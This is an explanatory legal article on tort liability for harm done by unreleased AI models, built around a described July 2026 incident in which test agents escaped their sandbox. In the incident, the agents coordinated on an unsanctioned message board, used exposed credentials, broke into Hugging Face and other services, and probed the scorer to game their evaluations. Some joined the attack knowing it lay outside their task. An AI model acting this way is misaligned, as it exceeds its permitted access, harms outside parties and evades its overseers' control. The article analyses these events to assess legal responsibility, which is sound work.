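# Tort liability for harm caused by AI models that were never released

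## How an unreleased model can harm outsiders, and what a tort claim requires

Tort law lets people sue whoever is legally responsible for a civil wrong they have suffered, other than a breach of contract. Most legal writing on torts and artificial intelligence concerns products people buy or use, such as self-driving cars, medical devices and chatbots. But an AI model can also injure people before its developer has offered it to anyone.

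An unreleased model is an AI model, or a version of one, that its developer has not sold, licensed or opened to outside users. The developer is the company that trains the model and, while the model stays in-house, also runs it. If such a model breaks into someone's computers, the victim usually has no contract with the developer and so cannot sue for breach of one. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the common law of torts as the regime that governs a new technology by default, before any legislature has acted. He considers American regulation of AI development so limited that tort law will, for now, be the main legal control on serious physical risks.

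### What developers do with a model in-house

Internal use means training a model, testing it, or putting it to work inside the company that made it. All three now involve agents, which are models that can take a series of actions on a computer, such as running code or installing software, with little or no human direction.

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts tasks repeatedly while the training software adjusts it towards whatever scored well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the usual setting for these tasks as a "sandbox", an isolated virtual machine that limits what code the model can run and what its actions can affect. So a model that is still in training, and may never become a product, already acts on real machines that are connected, at least indirectly, to a real network.

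Capability tests carry an extra hazard because testers switch off some safeguards to find out the most a model can do. The version under test therefore tends to be less restrained than the public versions, and it may also be more capable.

Ramakrishnan says the main purpose of internal deployment is to improve and automate AI research. Developers also use models to test and monitor other models, and some hope to build automated safety researchers. He adds that a company could have its models trade on the financial markets, and that some may already be doing so, since the public record doesn't rule it out.

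### How the harm reaches outsiders

An unreleased model can harm outsiders most directly by acting as an agent on their computers. It may have internet access for a legitimate reason, or it may get around the controls meant to block it. The victim faces the same consequences as after any break-in, such as copied data, exposed passwords and systems to rebuild, even though no person chose the target.

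Theft of a model causes harm more slowly, but the harm may be worse. Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever has a copy can run the model. Ramakrishnan points out that developers create a risk of misuse when they fail to guard weights against insiders and outside attackers, including hostile states. He also notes that anyone with a little technical skill can retrain a deliberately published model to remove its safeguards. The same is true of a stolen copy, which the developer can no longer monitor, correct or recall. Theft also complicates an injured person's lawsuit against the developer, because a criminal act came between the developer's conduct and the harm.

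A model can also direct physical or biological work. If laboratory staff or automated equipment carry out an experiment it designed, a mistake could release a pathogen or a toxic chemical into the neighbourhood. Ramakrishnan counts biological catastrophe among the most salient risks of frontier AI development. None of the 2026 incidents described below took this form, and any legal argument about it has to proceed by analogy with ordinary laboratories and chemical plants. This kind of accident differs from the others because it can cause illness or death, which tort law compensates far more readily than lost data or disruption to a company's engineering work.

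### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the machines that run its live service. OpenAI had not told the agents to do this. It had given them ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must exploit a software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", to prove it succeeded.

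The intrusion involved two models, GPT‑5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model that drove most of it. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release"; a week later the company added that it was a research prototype it had never intended to release. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models "was not released to the public", which implies that Sol had been. OpenAI's contrast between Sol and a "pre-release" model suggests the same.

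But the version of Sol under test differed from the one customers use. OpenAI had reduced both models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, and it ran them without the production classifiers, which are separate programs that block high-risk cyber activity. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the models also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of actions that accompany its deployed systems. If an "unreleased model" includes an unreleased version of a released model, there is a fair argument that both qualify. The classification matters because product liability depends on a sale or supply, and official statements have not always been careful about it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a letter from a group of states, describes OpenAI as "releasing"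 an experimental model in July. On OpenAI's account, no outsider ever received that model, although its agents reached the internet.

The trouble had started in training two months before, on 8 May, when an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not reach the files it needed. It tried and failed to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents then began leaving notes for one another on that server, although OpenAI had meant many of them to work in isolation. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed part of the activity. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

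On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the improvised message board or what it signified. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, and the dates support that reading.

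Within a day of the restart, agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. On 9 July, one of them took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported the hack after Modal's chief technology officer confirmed it. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. According to the OpenAI technical report, agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

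Hugging Face detected the intruders itself, with monitoring software that uses AI to sift security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer or partner data, and it did not know whose model had carried out the attack. It had rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and notified law enforcement.

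OpenAI did not know at that stage either. From 13 July the agents had turned back towards OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained administrator control of a research cluster, but OpenAI began a proper investigation only on 19 July, after an alert there. The next day it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, says OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI went public on 21 July. Its statement that day said its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity, whereas the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, in a suit filed that November, alleges that OpenAI realised it had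 lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. Both accounts may be partly right, since OpenAI's staff had found something wrong on their own network but seem to have learned from Hugging Face what the agents had done outside it.

The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on site at OpenAI for the investigation. METR evaluates AI systems. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

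OpenAI had first said that the agents were looking for test solutions in Hugging Face's database, but METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had been given exercises that were impossible to solve as set. They had found other ways to produce the flags, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

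METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at around $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools they called "often-unreliable" to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. More important for a lawsuit, the scope of their work excluded OpenAI's investigation process and the earlier incidents in training. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but hardly any evidence of whether OpenAI took proper care. On that question, the public has OpenAI's own account and its opponents' allegations.

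Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' activity records for researchers to study and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. The company did not ask for damages. The Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) says Delangue later told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers. He also described "good" talks with OpenAI. TechSpot noted that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

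### Other incidents in 2026

The same episode had smaller victims. OpenAI identified four accounts on four other services that its agents had entered with publicly exposed credentials. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. The company also mentioned a few more accounts accessed in other evaluations.

Delangue told CNN that OpenAI was not the only developer with such problems. He pointed to Anthropic, which had run an internal check and reported the results after OpenAI acknowledged the incident. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, which recounts his remarks, does not identify any Anthropic model, so it is unclear from that account whether an unreleased one was involved.

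The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* highlights the allegation that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The state calls the agents "experimental", which suggests, but does not establish, that they ran on an unreleased model. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK rightly warns against reading that figure as 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has yet tested these allegations.

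### What a claimant has to prove

To win damages, a claimant must fit the facts to a wrong that the law already recognises, known as a cause of action. Bad conduct that causes a loss is not enough by itself. The claimant must usually prove each element of the cause of action as more likely than not. For the Hugging Face intrusion, possible causes of action include negligence, unauthorised access to computers, and liability for unusually dangerous activities. Their elements differ, so the same break-in can satisfy one but not another. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

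The claimant must then prove both factual and legal causation. Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. OpenAI's published reports largely establish this for Hugging Face, but on 16 July Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack and did not know whom to sue. A victim whose attacker never comes forward may never find out. Legal causation, or proximate cause, limits how remote a consequence a defendant must pay for. OpenAI might argue that credentials users had left exposed, or flaws in Hugging Face's own software, partly explain what happened.

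The claimant must also have suffered damage of a kind that the law compensates. Hugging Face spent money rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and hiring specialists. It is not obvious how much of that expense counts, because the law treats financial loss more cautiously than injury to people or property. If an agent opened and read an account but changed nothing, the owner has suffered an intrusion but perhaps no loss that they can recover in negligence.

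The last part of a claim is the remedy. Damages are meant to put the claimant in the position it would have been in without the wrong. A court can also issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or stop doing it, and may add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Delangue was probably asking for more in negotiation than Hugging Face could have won at trial, because a judge measures damages by the claimant's loss, not by the cost of protecting the wider AI community.

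### Fault and strict liability

Causes of action differ most in what the claimant must prove about the defendant's conduct. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant meant to do wrong or failed to take reasonable care. Negligence covers the second case, where the defendant owed a duty of care and caused harm by breaching it. Under strict liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. For example, a company that demolishes a building with explosives is typically liable for a neighbour's cracked walls however skilfully it laid the charges, provided the neighbour proves that the blast caused the cracks.

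A negligence trial against OpenAI would centre on the alert of 27 June, the decision to let the run continue and the restart on 7 July. OpenAI would answer that its agents got out through a flaw in another company's software that nobody had known about. Under strict liability, most of that evidence would be irrelevant for either side, and the parties would argue instead about whether testing such a model is the kind of activity strict liability covers.

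Much of the earlier scholarship on AI favours strict liability or another alternative to negligence. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it lets a court weigh the benefits that a risky activity brings to people other than the developer. A developer that must pay for every injury but receives only part of the activity's benefits may hold back useful models. This argument has less force for a test run than for a product, because outsiders gain from a test only indirectly, through the safer or more capable model that may result.

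### Where the rules come from, and whom they protect

Tort law in the United States is mainly state law, and mainly common law, meaning rules that judges develop case by case and that bind lower courts in the same state. A statute prevails over common law where the two conflict, but they often govern the same question together. For example, section 1714 of California's Civil Code has stated the general duty of ordinary care since 1872, and judges have supplied nearly all the detail. The Restatements are summaries of the common law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practitioners. Courts often follow them, but a Restatement becomes law in a state only so far as that state's courts adopt it. England, Australia and India also have common-law systems, but one country's decisions don't bind another's courts. EU member states have their own rules on civil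 wrongs, and EU legislation also applies in certain fields.

Employees are a large group of potential victims who mostly fall outside tort law. In the United States, an employee injured at work normally receives workers' compensation, a statutory scheme that pays set benefits without proof of fault and in exchange bars most lawsuits against the employer. A technician who falls ill after an experiment that a model designed would ordinarily claim under that scheme. The people with tort claims against the developer are outsiders, such as other companies, their users and the laboratory's neighbours. The technician's family is a borderline case. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that workers' compensation did not bar a claim by a woman who said her husband had brought COVID-19 home from his job, but that his employer had owed her no duty to prevent the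 infection.

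## Why product liability depends on a sale or supply

Product liability makes the makers and sellers of defective products pay for the harm those products cause. Courts developed it for goods that a business had sold or supplied to other people, whereas the developer of an unreleased AI model has kept the model to itself. Product liability may still seem the natural claim to an outsider whose systems the model has damaged, because it focuses more on what the model did than on what the company's staff knew or decided.

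### The American rule, step by step

American courts mostly work from two Restatement provisions. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) covers sellers of dangerously defective products. Section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), on which Ramakrishnan relies, covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products and have supplied a defective one.

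Product liability applies only to a defendant who is in the business of selling or distributing products and who sold or distributed the product that caused the harm. Somebody who sells an old lawnmower to a neighbour does not meet the first requirement. OpenAI, which sells access to AI models every day, would meet it if those models are products. A car maker whose test driver hits a pedestrian while driving a prototype meets the first requirement but not the second, because it has not sold the prototype, so the pedestrian would sue over the driving instead.

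The product must also have been defective when it was sold or distributed. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in a bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they would not see for themselves. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) explains that most courts now judge designs by some form of "risk-utility" test, which weighs a product's dangers against its benefits and resembles negligence. A claim over an AI agent that broke into a stranger's servers would normally concern a design defect, so even a claimant who could prove a sale would gain less from "strict" liability than the name suggests.

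Finally, the defect must have harmed a person or property, but the victim need not have bought anything. Section 402A left open whether people other than users and consumers could sue. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a nearly new car went out of control and struck an oncoming one, and the California Supreme Court held that the victims in the other car could rely on strict liability. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product or choose a reputable maker.

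If an OpenAI customer had been running a released model, and a defect in it had sent agents into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face could have sued as a bystander. It would still have had to show that the model was a product and that its losses counted as property damage. In the July tests, however, OpenAI ran the models itself. No outsider ever received the research prototype, so Hugging Face could not prove that it had been sold or distributed.

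### Whether software is a product

A developer that has sold a model can still argue that it provided a service, to which ordinary negligence rules apply. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled how to classify software. The Missouri Court of Appeals treated a ride-hailing app as a product in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025). In 2023, a federal judge in California held that certain design features of social media platforms were products or parts of products. The same year, a California state judge held that such platforms were not products under state law but allowed the negligence claims to proceed.

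In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major ruling on a chatbot built on a large language model, a federal trial court in Florida ruled for the claimant, but only on a motion to dismiss. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal claim similar to product liability.

Software companies have also escaped many tort claims through long contracts in which customers accept software "as is" and the developer disclaims all liability, according to the policy writer Dean Ball in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Those terms cannot bind a stranger whose computers an AI agent enters.

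Sharkey would have courts allow claims over anything that exposes society to grave and widespread harm, instead of asking whether it is tangible or resembles a professional's service. She thinks the scale at which AI can injure people justifies calling it a product. She argues partly from history. Before *MacPherson v. Buick*, only the dealership could sue the manufacturer over a defective car. That decision allowed negligence claims by people who had no contract with the manufacturer, including drivers and injured pedestrians. Judges expanded the law again when mass production spread the same defect across thousands of homes, and she sees AI as the next such change.

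She also gives practical reasons. A court that focuses on the defect does not have to reconstruct a developer's opaque practices, and lawsuits reveal dangers that pre-launch testing missed. She draws a comparison with medicines, whose side effects may appear only when a large and varied population takes them. The prospect of a lawsuit gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for dangers, and regulators can act on what it finds.

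All of this assumes that the product has been released. Sharkey explains that producers become liable only once a product has reached the market and hurt someone, and that this prospect gives them a reason to test thoroughly beforehand. In the Hugging Face case, the testing itself caused the harm. A rule that holds developers liable only for harm after release encourages longer and harder in-house testing without making that testing any safer. Sharkey would combine lawsuits with official review before launch, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. Under her scheme, a regulator would presumably have to deal with dangerous tests, but the United States has no such regulator for AI.

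### Internal use, stolen weights and free releases

Ramakrishnan concludes that product liability cannot replace negligence for AI developers, because only negligence covers all the ways they can do harm without selling a model. In his example of internal use, a developer uses an unreleased model on online message boards to try to sell people access to the company's other chatbots. The model endorses one man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer clearly has not sold or distributed the model.

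However, a court that treats a free chatbot as a distributed product might struggle to explain why the sales agent is different. Someone who uses the chatbot over the internet receives its replies but never a copy of the model, and the man on the message board also received only replies. This argument does not help Hugging Face, which had no dealings with OpenAI's models until they broke in.

Theft of a model's weights is a simpler case because the developer has not distributed anything. This is true whether an insider takes a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill, or a foreign adversary intercepts a copy being sent to a government body for classified testing.

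Publishing the weights for anyone to download is harder to classify. A court could treat the release as commercial distribution if the company had a commercial motive, such as lowering the cost of something customers use alongside its paid products. Ramakrishnan thinks a release without such a motive is almost certainly not commercial distribution.

Courts have extended strict liability beyond sellers before. In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970) the California Supreme Court applied it to businesses that lease or lend goods. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021) a California appeal court set out the policies behind such extensions, asking whether the defendant can help make the product safe, whether it may be the only business in the chain that the victim can reach, and whether it can spread the cost of compensation among the others in the chain. An in-house developer fully satisfies the first policy and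 is likely to be the only maker or supplier the victim could sue, but it has no distribution chain across which to spread the cost.

Ramakrishnan considers a further extension too aggressive, partly because product law makes everyone in the distribution chain liable. If a developer that publishes a model without commercial motive counts as a distributor, so does a hobbyist who builds that model into a free application. This is a good argument against extending the rule to free releases, but a weaker one against extending it to models kept in-house, because nobody is further down the chain.

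A better objection to covering internal use is that the extension would be hard to limit. A factory that builds a machine for its own workshop would become strictly liable to its neighbours for harm caused by any defect in it, and so would every company that writes its own software. American courts do impose strict liability for some activities on a business's own premises, but they choose those activities by how dangerous they are.

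The July intrusion also fits poorly with the idea of a defective product. OpenAI had deliberately made the models more likely to hack, so in that respect they worked as intended. The more obvious failures were in the sandbox, the monitoring and the response to alerts. Ramakrishnan warns that product liability law focuses jurors on the finished product rather than the procedures for making, testing and safeguarding it, and here a claimant's best evidence concerns those procedures. The company most clearly exposed to a product claim might be the supplier of the software whose flaw let the agents escape, because it had at least supplied something. That claim would also face serious difficulties, starting with whether the software is a product.

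### Limited access, evaluators' copies and altered versions

Developers often let a few outsiders use a model before the public can. If a developer charges selected companies for early access, the small number of customers should not matter, because the Restatement rule sets no minimum. A free preview for prospective customers probably counts as distribution too, because Section 20 of the 1998 Restatement includes among distributors those who provide products to others to promote their use "or some other commercial activity". In either case, the model is no longer unreleased in the sense used here.

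It is less certain whether giving a copy to an outside evaluator counts as commercial distribution. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release and gives a copy to a trusted third party for testing, unaware that a malicious insider has compromised the tester. Ramakrishnan sees no commercial distribution there, and the developer's decision not to sell the model supports that view. But if the evaluation takes place shortly before a launch, the developer may want a favourable report to help sell the model, and a claimant could then invoke the promotion clause in section 20.

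Even where a developer has distributed a model, the claimant must connect the harm to the version it distributed. This could be difficult with GPT‑5.6 Sol, assuming customers already had a version of it. OpenAI would argue that customers received a version with safeguards and that the less restrained version it was testing stayed in-house, much as the car maker has sold other cars but not the prototype.

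Hugging Face could reply that the defect was something both versions share, such as a tendency to act outside the assigned task. This argument is stronger for software than for cars, because two copies of a model can be exactly identical, unlike two cars. But Hugging Face would still have to explain why selling one copy makes OpenAI liable, as a seller, for another copy that it kept.

A claimant has a simpler case when something the model helped to make causes the harm. If an unreleased model writes faulty code and the developer ships that code in a product, the developer has supplied a faulty product, even though the model stayed in-house.

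### First use under the European directive

In European law, product liability can also be triggered by putting a product into service. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it does not cover a model first used in July 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs earlier products.

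Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product, which settles the argument about whether it counts as one. Recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation of the directive, names AI systems and adds that it makes no difference whether users store the software on a device or reach it through the cloud. An aside in Hyperdimensional that Europe's software liability rules leave out all AI systems is therefore wrong about this directive. It seems to refer to the separate AI Liability Directive, which has since been withdrawn.

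Placing a product on the market means its "first making available" in the Union, and making it available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting it into service means "the first use of a product in the Union", also in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has already placed it on the market. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it "did not place the product on the market or put it into service". A developer in Europe therefore bears the burden of proof on this point, whereas in the United States the claimant has to prove distribution.

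It is unclear whether a developer's own use of a model puts it into service. The European Union's definition requires a first use but does not say that the user must be someone else. Article 4 also defines manufacturers to include a person who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". Those words would have little point if a manufacturer's own use could never make it liable.

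The European Union's Product Liability Directive defines "putting into service" to include use "whether in return for payment or free of charge", which suggests a user other than the maker. Recital 26 gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples, and these are usually first used on a customer's premises. Recital 50 describes putting into service as normally the moment when a product leaves the manufacturer's control, though "normally" allows for exceptions.

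The nearest precedent is *Veedfald* (2001), which the Court of Justice of the European Communities decided under the 1985 directive. The directive exempted a producer that had not "put the product into circulation". A Danish hospital's dispensary had made a defective fluid for flushing donated kidneys, and it ruined a kidney that Henning Veedfald was about to receive from his brother. The public authority that owned both this hospital and the one that used the fluid argued that the product was for internal use and had never left its control. The court read the exemptions narrowly and rejected the argument. It held that the authority had put the fluid into circulation by using it to prepare an organ for a patient. The authority's continued control of the fluid did not matter, because a patient has to enter the hospital to receive treatment.

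The ruling would help people who come to a developer for a service, such as clients of a firm that advises them using its own unreleased model. It helps Hugging Face much less, because Hugging Face never entered OpenAI's sphere of control. The Court of Justice of the European Communities also said the exemption mainly covers products that someone other than the producer has removed from the manufacturing process. Recital 49 of the new directive preserves that idea, so a developer would normally have a defence if a thief used an unreleased model's weights. The court also excluded from liability uses contrary to the producer's intention, such as use before manufacture is complete. This exclusion fits awkwardly when a developer tests a model still in training, because the model is unfinished but the developer is running it on purpose.

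The directive probably covers an unreleased model that a developer uses commercially in the Union, for example to write software for its products or to trade on financial markets. Coverage is more doubtful when the developer is only testing the model's capabilities, because it is still examining the model, although a claimant could answer that commercial developers test models in order to sell them. Coverage is even more doubtful for an early training run. The first use must also take place in the Union. If a developer runs a model on American servers and its agents break into a computer in Paris, the claimant would have to argue that the break-in was itself a use of the model in the Union.

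The European Union's directive might also cover an altered version of a released model. Under recital 40, a product that its maker substantially modifies through a software update counts as newly available, or newly in service, when the change is made. Removing a model's safeguards increases the danger, which is one part of the test for a substantial modification. But the recital seems meant for updates to a product that people already use, and altering a separate copy for a test does not change the customers' version.

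If the directive does apply, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable under Recital 32 for harm that behaviour causes. The developer could still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

### Who can claim in Europe, and for what

Most victims of a computer intrusion would gain nothing from a broad reading of these triggers. Article 5 of the EU's Product Liability Directive gives only human beings a right to compensation, so a company like Hugging Face has no claim of its own. A company can take over an injured individual's claim, as an insurer does after paying out, but that does not let it recover its own losses.

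The directive also limits the kinds of damage that count:

| Damage | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| To people | Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | |
| To property | Private property, and property with both private and professional uses | The defective product itself; property used only for professional purposes |
| To data | Destruction or corruption of private data | Data with any professional use |

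These limits exclude damage to production servers and company code repositories. Copying data does not count as destroying or corrupting it, and the recitals of the European Union's directive treat data leaks as a separate matter. Under the recitals, pure economic loss and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. If an agent used a person's exposed password, that person would therefore have no claim under the directive for that alone. If an agent wiped a hobbyist's private dataset, the hobbyist could recover the cost of restoring it, but would have no such loss if a free backup existed.

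The laboratory accident fits the directive much better. If an unreleased model designed an experiment that made the neighbours ill, the neighbours would be natural persons with personal injuries, and a company's laboratory work could well be a commercial use. They would still have to prove that a defect in the model caused the illness. Member states may not widen the directive's scheme, but the neighbours could still bring claims under national law on other grounds, such as fault.

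### The British supply defence

Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which it passed to implement the 1985 directive. The Act makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but section 4 gives a defence to a producer that has never supplied the product to anyone else. Under the new European directive, putting a product into service can also trigger liability. The Act has no such trigger, so it gives a stronger defence to a developer that has kept a model entirely to itself.

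Once a copy goes to someone outside the developer, the British rule may be broader. Section 46 defines supply to include lending and giving goods away, so lending a copy to an evaluator could qualify without any argument about promotion. However, it is doubtful whether software delivered over a network counts as "goods" under the Act. A company claiming for damaged property would face another obstacle, because the Act covers property damage only if the property is of a kind ordinarily meant for private use and the owner mainly intended to use it that way.

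## Negligence: the duty of care and its breach during internal use

A negligence claim concerns how the defendant behaved, so it makes no difference whether anyone bought or received the model. In American courts, a judge decides whether there was a duty of care, normally for a whole category of cases, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it.

### Where the duty comes from

Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm (2010), anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. Physical harm means bodily injury or damage to land or tangible belongings. The duty applies even if the victim never dealt with the defendant. A court can make an exception for a class of cases only if it identifies a principle or policy that justifies the exception.

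California reaches much the same position through the general duty of ordinary care in section 1714 of its Civil Code. The leading case is *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest badly injured his hand on a cracked tap in his host's bathroom. Older law gave social guests less protection than customers. The California Supreme Court abandoned that distinction and held that judges should make exceptions to section 1714 only where public policy clearly supports them.

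The court listed what a judge should consider before making an exception to the duty of care: how foreseeable and how certain the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance. The duty therefore applies by default, and the defendant has to argue for an exception.

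Foreseeability also matters to breach, where the jury considers it more specifically. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a motorist died when he veered off a freeway and hit a truck whose driver had pulled over for a snack. The California Supreme Court explained that the judge asks only whether this general kind of conduct tends to cause this general kind of harm. The jury decides whether the driver was careless to stop at that place and time.

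### An agent that leaves its test environment

A developer creates the risk by its own conduct when it runs an agent that can break into computers. An AI model is not a legal person, so it does not count as an independent wrongdoer between the company and the victim. Ramakrishnan notes that in California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code also stops defendants from pleading the AI's autonomy as a defence.

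If an escaped agent disabled hospital equipment and a patient died, a judge would have little reason to exempt the developer from the duty of care. The harm would be grave and closely connected to the test, and the developer would have chosen when and how to run it. Hugging Face has a weaker case because it lost mostly data and staff time, and the duty to avoid causing purely financial loss is much narrower.

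A developer's best argument against a duty would be the burden on the community, since the prospect of lawsuits might discourage capability tests that reveal dangers before release. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Kuciemba*, the case of the worker's wife infected with COVID-19. It agreed that such infections were foreseeable but refused to impose a duty, because almost any employer might then have faced claims from its workers' households. By contrast, only a handful of well-funded companies test advanced hacking ability. A court could also protect useful testing by keeping the duty and considering the value of the tests when deciding whether the developer took enough care.

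English law has a closer precedent in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Young offenders on a training exercise escaped from an island while their supervisors slept, took a yacht and damaged another moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the owner of the damaged yacht a duty of care. Lord Diplock limited the duty to people with property near the place of custody, which the escapers were likely to steal or damage as they got away. An agent with an internet connection can reach computers far from where it runs, so an English judge would have to decide whether the duty protects the owner of every connected computer, or only those with some visible link to the test, as Hugging Face had through the AI models and datasets on its platform.

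### Stolen weights and other people's crimes

If criminals steal a model's weights and use them to attack a hospital, the developer will blame the criminals. American law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a claimant needs either a special relationship, such as a school's with its pupils, or proof that the defendant helped create the danger. A developer has no special relationship with the people a thief may later attack, so the claimant would argue that training a dangerous model and guarding it badly created the danger. Section 19 of the 2010 Restatement supports this argument, since under it conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably permits another person's misconduct.

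California's cases on stolen vehicles suggest when an owner may owe a duty to people harmed by someone else's unauthorized use. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a car owner who had left the key in the ignition owed no duty to a motorcyclist whom the thief hit. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court upheld liability for a bulldozer left unlocked on a hilltop. Young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it and jumped off, and it ploughed through a house. The court treated the bulldozer differently because of the damage it could do in untrained hands and because such machines attract curious people.

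The weights of a model with strong hacking abilities are more like the bulldozer than an ordinary car, because they are far more dangerous and thieves want them for what makes them dangerous. But courts do not automatically hold the owner of a dangerous thing responsible for a thief's crimes. Ramakrishnan cites *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which the North Carolina Supreme Court refused to hold the defendants liable merely because they owned a gun that someone else took and used illegally. The claimant would need to show that the developer had reason to expect theft and failed to take a sensible precaution.

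How much security the developer owed would depend partly on its cost. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a shop worker whom an intruder had raped argued that her employer's landlord should have hired security guards. The California Supreme Court held that the more burdensome a precaution is, the more foreseeable the crime must be, and that a claimant could rarely establish a duty to hire guards without evidence of similar crimes on the premises. By this reasoning, it would be easy to require a developer to record who copies its model weights, but harder to require defences that could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

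A developer that has publicly warned about theft by hostile states would struggle to argue that such a theft was unforeseeable. It could still argue that no affordable defence would have worked, and published guidance would help a court judge that argument. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that Ramakrishnan cites, describes 38 ways of attacking weights and sets out the levels of security needed against increasingly skilled attackers.

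### An employee who misuses a research model

Suppose a researcher breaks into a former partner's email using a model that no longer refuses hacking requests. The developer might be vicariously liable for the researcher's wrong, but negligence concerns the developer's own conduct. Section 41 of the 2010 Restatement gives an employer a duty of care when the job makes it easier for an employee to harm others, as access to an unrestricted hacking tool clearly does.

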